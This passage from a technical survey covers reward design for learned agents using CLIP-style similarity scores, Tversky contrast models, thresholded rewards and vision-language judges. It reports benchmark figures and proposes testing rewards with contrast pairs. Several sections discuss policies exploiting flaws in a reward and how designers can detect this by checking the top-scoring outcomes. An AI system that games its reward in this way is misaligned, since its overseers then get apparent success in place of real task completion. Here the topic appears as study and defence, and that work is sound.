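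If the encoder doesn't record a distinction well enough, more training with near misses may teach it to. Yuksekgonul and colleagues made NegCLIP by fine-tuning CLIP on captions with swapped words. Kang and colleagues tested NegCLIP on which attribute belongs to which object, where objects are, and negation. The table also includes Kang and colleagues' own method, which the next part explains.

| Scorer | Attributes | Position (WhatsUp) | Negation (NegBench) |
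|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 61.3% | 31.9% | 39.2% |
| NegCLIP | 72.4% | 33.2% | 31.4% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 61.8% | 30.5% | 41.5% |
| Dense similarity maps on ViT-B/16 | 68.1% | 63.7% | 48.6% |
| Chance | 50% | 25% | 25% |

NegCLIP improved by 11 points on attributes, where the wrong captions resemble the negatives it was trained on. It hardly changed on position, and it got worse on negation. On Kang and colleagues' pictures of simple shapes, it was no better than chance at matching colours to objects. Training with harder negatives therefore seems to teach a model the distinctions in those negatives rather than a general sensitivity to details in captions.

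A model trained on negated captions can also learn a shortcut. In *SpaceVLM*, Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi (2025) tested ConCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on such captions. On multiple-choice questions where the right answer said what was absent, ConCLIP was correct 32.9% of the time, compared with 6.6% for CLIP. When the right answer said what was present, ConCLIP was correct 15.6% of the time, compared with 70.0% for CLIP. A model that had learned to judge captions by whether they contain "not" would produce a pattern like this. CLIP-NegFull, another version trained on different synthetic captions, made a similar gain on absent objects without the loss on present ones. A designer who adds negated captions should therefore include both true and false ones.

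### Keeping more than one vector

CLIP's encoders split an image into patches and a text into tokens, but the usual score uses only one summary vector for each. Kang and colleagues keep the pieces and compute the cosine between every text token $t_i$ and every image patch $p_j$:

$$M_{ij} = \cos(t_i, p_j)$$

A small network with two convolutional layers turns the dense cosine similarity map into a score. One axis of this grid follows the order of the words and the other follows the layout of the picture, so the network can use the positions of the matches. BERTScore starts from a similar grid but takes the best match for each token regardless of its position.

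Words such as "left of" don't match any particular image patch. Kang and colleagues therefore replaced the rows for these words with fixed random numbers, different for each expression, which the network learned to recognise as labels. They trained the network on about 20,000 examples with hard negatives and left CLIP unchanged.

Accuracy on position rose from 30.5% to 63.7%. Accuracy on matching colours to simple shapes improved less, reaching 39.9%, where chance is 25%. The training captions were short and followed templates, and the gains mostly disappeared on longer natural captions. When the wrong caption had two objects swapped, one version of the method scored 59.8% and plain CLIP scored 60.2%. Using a language model to find new relation words and simplify the captions raised the method's score to 63.8%. All these tests used fixed pictures and captions, so they don't show how the network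 would perform as a reward, when a policy could search for grids that it scores incorrectly.

SpaceVLM deals with negation by embedding two texts, the wanted content and the forbidden content, and needs no training of CLIP. Let $e_a$ be the embedding of "a photo of a kitchen" and $e_n$ that of "a photo of people". Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues draw a region around each that contains everything with a cosine of at least $t$. The target is the part of the kitchen region that lies outside the people region, and the score is the cosine between the image and the direction at the target's centre:

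$$d = \frac{\sin(\phi + \theta/2)}{\sin\theta}\, e_a - \frac{\sin(\phi - \theta/2)}{\sin\theta}\, e_n$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two texts and $\phi = \arccos t$ is the angular radius of each region. If the texts have a cosine of 0.85 and $t = 0.92$, then $d = 1.19\,e_a - 0.24\,e_n$. The reward rises as the image looks more like a kitchen and falls as it looks more like people.

In NegBench's multiple-choice test on everyday photos, this raised CLIP's accuracy from 39.2% to 66.3%, and from 6.6% to 71.8% on questions whose correct answer described what was absent. On the larger ViT-B/16 model, it scored 68.1%, compared with 48.6% for the dense maps. It also helped an image generator that takes its prompt as a CLIP embedding. On 107 prompts with a negation, the share of images that showed the wanted object without the forbidden one rose from 27.3% to 59.7%, as judged by a vision-language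 model.

The method ends with a single vector, even though Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues argue that no single vector can represent "not a cat". Their proof shows only that no vector can score every picture without a cat above some fixed positive number. A vector could still separate those pictures from cats with a negative cut-off. The reverse of the "cat" vector, for example, might score cats at −0.9 and unrelated pictures near 0. So the success of SpaceVLM is further evidence that CLIP fails with negation because of how it encodes the sentence, not because of a limit in the embedding space.

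The method relies heavily on a language model to split each caption into its wanted and forbidden parts. For a reward with one fixed goal, the designer can split the goal by hand. Two problems remain. First, if the two texts are so far apart that their regions don't overlap, which happens at $t = 0.92$ when their cosine is below about 0.69, the second term changes sign and the formula rewards resemblance to the forbidden text. Second, the score only penalizes people in the kitchen and doesn't rule them out. In the example above, a generator could offset a rise of 0.09 in similarity to people by raising the similarity to a kitchen by 0.018. To ban people strictly, the designer needs a separate check that sets the reward to zero when people appear.

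### Weighing omissions and extras separately

None of these repairs lets the designer say that a missing cup is worse than an extra rug. The contrast model does, and Doumbouya and colleagues made it trainable. They keep Tversky's formula and measure the shared features by

$$f(A \cap B) = \sum_k \Psi(a \cdot f_k,\; b \cdot f_k)\;\mathbb{1}[a \cdot f_k > 0 \text{ and } b \cdot f_k > 0]$$

where $\Psi$ combines the two amounts, for instance by multiplying them or taking the smaller one. Training can adjust the feature vectors $f_k$ because the amounts change smoothly, even though having a feature is all or nothing.

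Besides the bird classifier described earlier, they put the layer into GPT-2, a small language model, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. When they trained the model from scratch, using the same word vectors for input and output, perplexity fell from 136.0 to 125.9 with 35% fewer parameters. When they started from GPT-2's published weights and again shared the word vectors, perplexity rose from 20.0 to 20.5. The layer can also be hard to train. In a test on a simple logical function, training never found a solution from some random starting points.

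Learned weights could be wrong for a reward. In the trained networks, $\alpha$ was larger than $\beta$, so features found only in the input counted for more than features found only in the stored prototype. If the outcome is the input and the goal is the prototype, these weights penalise the extra rug more than the missing cup.

There appears to be no published experiment that trains a policy on this embedding version. A simpler relative has served as a training reward, though for labelled text and not for embeddings. Hashimoto and Raman (2022), in *GROOT*, trained models to mark spans such as brands and prices in search queries. In "black & decker blender", marking "black" as a colour could make a shop hide every blender that isn't black, so a false label may do more harm than a missing one. One of their rewards modifies Tversky's ratio model:

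$$R = \frac{\text{TP} - c\,\text{FP}}{\text{TP} + \gamma\,\text{FP} + \omega\,\text{FN}}$$

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct, false and missing labels. The paper sets $c = 1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\omega = 1$. If the right answer has four labels, finding three and adding no false ones earns 0.75, while finding all four and adding a false one earns 0.67. Training raised the reward of the model's top answer slightly, from 0.815 to 0.835 on one dataset and from 0.615 to 0.634 on another.

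The effect of unequal weights is clearer with a different reward, in which Hashimoto and Raman gave precision four times as much weight as recall. On restaurant queries, precision rose as intended, from 0.803 to 0.821, but recall fell from 0.814 to 0.766.

Their features were labels that a program could count. For images, a designer would first need a detector or a set of learned features that correspond to things people care about. With such a list, each feature can have its own weight $w_i$, as in *Learning Tversky Similarity* (2020):

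$$S(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, x_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i\,\big[x_i y_i + \alpha\, x_i (1 - y_i) + \beta\,(1 - x_i)\, y_i\big]}$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are 1 if the outcome and the goal have feature $i$, and 0 otherwise. This separates the harmless rug from the forbidden dog, which cosine treats alike. With $\alpha = 1$ and a weight of 1 for each of the four requested objects, a rug with a weight of 0.1 lowers a perfect score to 0.98, and a dog with a weight of 1 lowers it to 0.80.

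### Paying less often

A designer who can't improve the score can still pay out on it more cautiously. BiMI, the reward that Huang and colleagues proposed after their experiments with false positives, pays at most once per instruction:

$$r = \max\big(\mathbb{1}[\,p(l \mid \text{behaviour}) \ge \hat{q}\,] - p(l),\; 0\big)$$

Here $p(l \mid \text{behaviour})$ is the similarity score for instruction $l$. Huang and colleagues set the threshold $\hat{q}$ from recordings that match their instructions, so that a chosen share of them, say 90%, would pass. The term $p(l)$ comes from mutual information, which measures how much the behaviour reveals about the instruction. Here $p(l)$ is the fraction of time steps in the previous round of training at which the score for $l$ passed the threshold. If the score for climbing the ladder passed at 60% of those steps, the reward for climbing it shrinks from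 1 to 0.4.

The table gives results for Pixl2R, the reward that uses only the latest frame.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R, paid once above the threshold | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R and curiosity | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
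| Pixl2R with BiMI, and curiosity | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

BiMI tripled the Minigrid score, but curiosity alone did nearly as well as the two combined, so most of the gain came from undoing harm. The instructions clearly helped only in Montezuma's Revenge, where agents earned very little for falling off cliffs and reached the key in the first room more often. In Crafter, every version with a similarity reward scored far below curiosity alone, and subtracting $p(l)$ gave a worse result than using the threshold by itself. This may be because subtracting $p(l)$ cuts the reward for frequent successes as well as for frequent false alarms.

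A threshold can't add a distinction that the score lacks. If real red pills score between 0.27 and 0.33 and a blue one scores 0.30, any threshold that accepts most of the red ones may also accept the blue one.

### Judges that read both items together

A designer can also replace the score with a judge that reads the outcome and the goal together. PrefBERT and the judge in Pref-GRPO both led to better training results than the similarity scores or separate ratings they replaced. Such judges still make mistakes.

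In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured those mistakes while training a robot arm to stack blocks, open books, wipe a whiteboard, scoop snacks and draw circles. Their judge, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, is given 16 frames of an attempt and asked whether the robot completed the instruction. On 40 attempts that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge passed 15 of the 22 successes and 8 of the 18 failures when it answered with a plain yes or no. With only 18 failures, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from about a fifth to two thirds.

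Such errors matter more when success is rare. Before this training, the robot succeeded in 22% of its attempts to draw a circle. If the judge made errors at the same rates on that task, only about 30% of the attempts it passed would be real successes.

Guo and colleagues therefore stopped using the plain answer and accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. They report that this greatly reduced false positives. A higher threshold can also reject more real successes, but that was acceptable here. They used the judge to pick good attempts for the robot to imitate from 500 simulated ones per task, so a rejected success only left the robot with fewer examples.

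Over two rounds, the average success rate rose from 46% to 87%, compared with 75% when the robot imitated only its real successes. Imitation also creates less incentive to exploit the judge than reinforcement learning does, because raising an attempt's probability of "yes" from 0.81 to 0.99 brings no extra reward.

The simulator in the same project, a video model that predicts the results of the robot's actions, also produced false positives. Even a careful judge can't correct for a video that shows the wrong outcome. Adding failures to the simulator's training data fixed most of the problem. After training on expert demonstrations, it showed success in 11 of 20 cases where the real robot had failed. When its training data also included the robot's own attempts, many of them failures, the number fell to 1 of 20.

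### Testing a reward before training

A designer can test a reward for missing distinctions before training anything, and two of the projects above suggest that such tests are informative. Rocamonde and colleagues found that rewards that agreed better with hand-labelled pictures tended to train better policies, and Baumli and colleagues found the same for rewards that were more accurate on recorded episodes. But recordings of experts contain few of the mistakes that a policy will make, so the designer has to create examples of those mistakes deliberately.

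The most useful examples are pairs of outcomes that differ only in the intended distinction. For the red pill, the designer renders each scene twice with the same room, lighting and camera, once with the agent taking the red pill and once with the blue one. The average difference in score within pairs is the gap, $\Delta$. The designer also needs the spread, $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the scores among valid outcomes. Valid outcomes all deserve the same reward, so the spread measures how strongly the score responds to things that don't matter.

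If both kinds of outcome have the same spread and follow a bell curve, a random valid outcome beats a random invalid one with probability

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the designer renders 40 pairs and scores them with a plain cosine. The red pill scores higher in 36 of them, or 90%. That overstates the accuracy to expect in training, where attempts also differ in lighting and many other ways. The gap is only 0.008 and the spread is 0.020, so the ratio is 0.4 and $P$ is 61%.

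The designer then tries a contrast, subtracting each image's cosine with "take the blue pill" from its cosine with "take the red pill". Lighting affects both cosines about equally, so the spread falls to 0.006. The gap grows to 0.015, which makes the ratio 2.5 and $P$ 96%.

Colour is only one distinction the reward can miss, so the test also needs cases like the altered recordings that Huang and colleagues used. In a truncated case, the video stops before the agent picks up the pill. A reversed case plays the video backwards, so the agent puts the pill down. A negated case keeps the video and changes the instruction to "do not take the red pill". Here are the invented results for all four cases.

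| Invalid case | Gap, plain cosine | Gap ÷ spread | Gap, with contrast | Gap ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue pill | 0.008 | 0.4 | 0.015 | 2.5 |
| Truncated | 0.004 | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.7 |
| Reversed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negated | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.2 |

The contrast fixed the colour case but little else. A reward that scores frames one at a time cannot detect the reversed video, because the same frames give the same average in any order. Detecting the reversal requires a score that uses several frames and their order. For the truncated case, the designer could add a check that the pill is in the agent's hand at the end. The negated case matters only if the agent will receive instructions with "not" in them, so the designer can ignore it if the agent always gets the same instruction.

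No one has established how large the ratio should be, and it doesn't measure everything. A negative gap means that the wrong outcome earns the higher reward. A small positive gap is less serious in principle, because the best-lit red pill still earns more than the best-lit blue one. But the policy may never learn to prefer the red pill if it rarely takes it, or if differences in lighting change the reward much more than the difference in colour does.

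The pairs also cover only the failures that the designer thought of. A policy may find others, such as the hotel review that BLEURT scored so highly, so the designer should keep checking the highest-scoring outcomes by hand during training, since an exploited error will show up there first. If 45 of the top 50 meet the goal early in training and only 20 do later, while the average reward has gone up, the policy is exploiting the score. Even if all 50 met the goal, the failure rate could still be up to about 6%. The designer can turn each new kind of failure into a new set of pairs and use them to test the next version of the reward before training continues.
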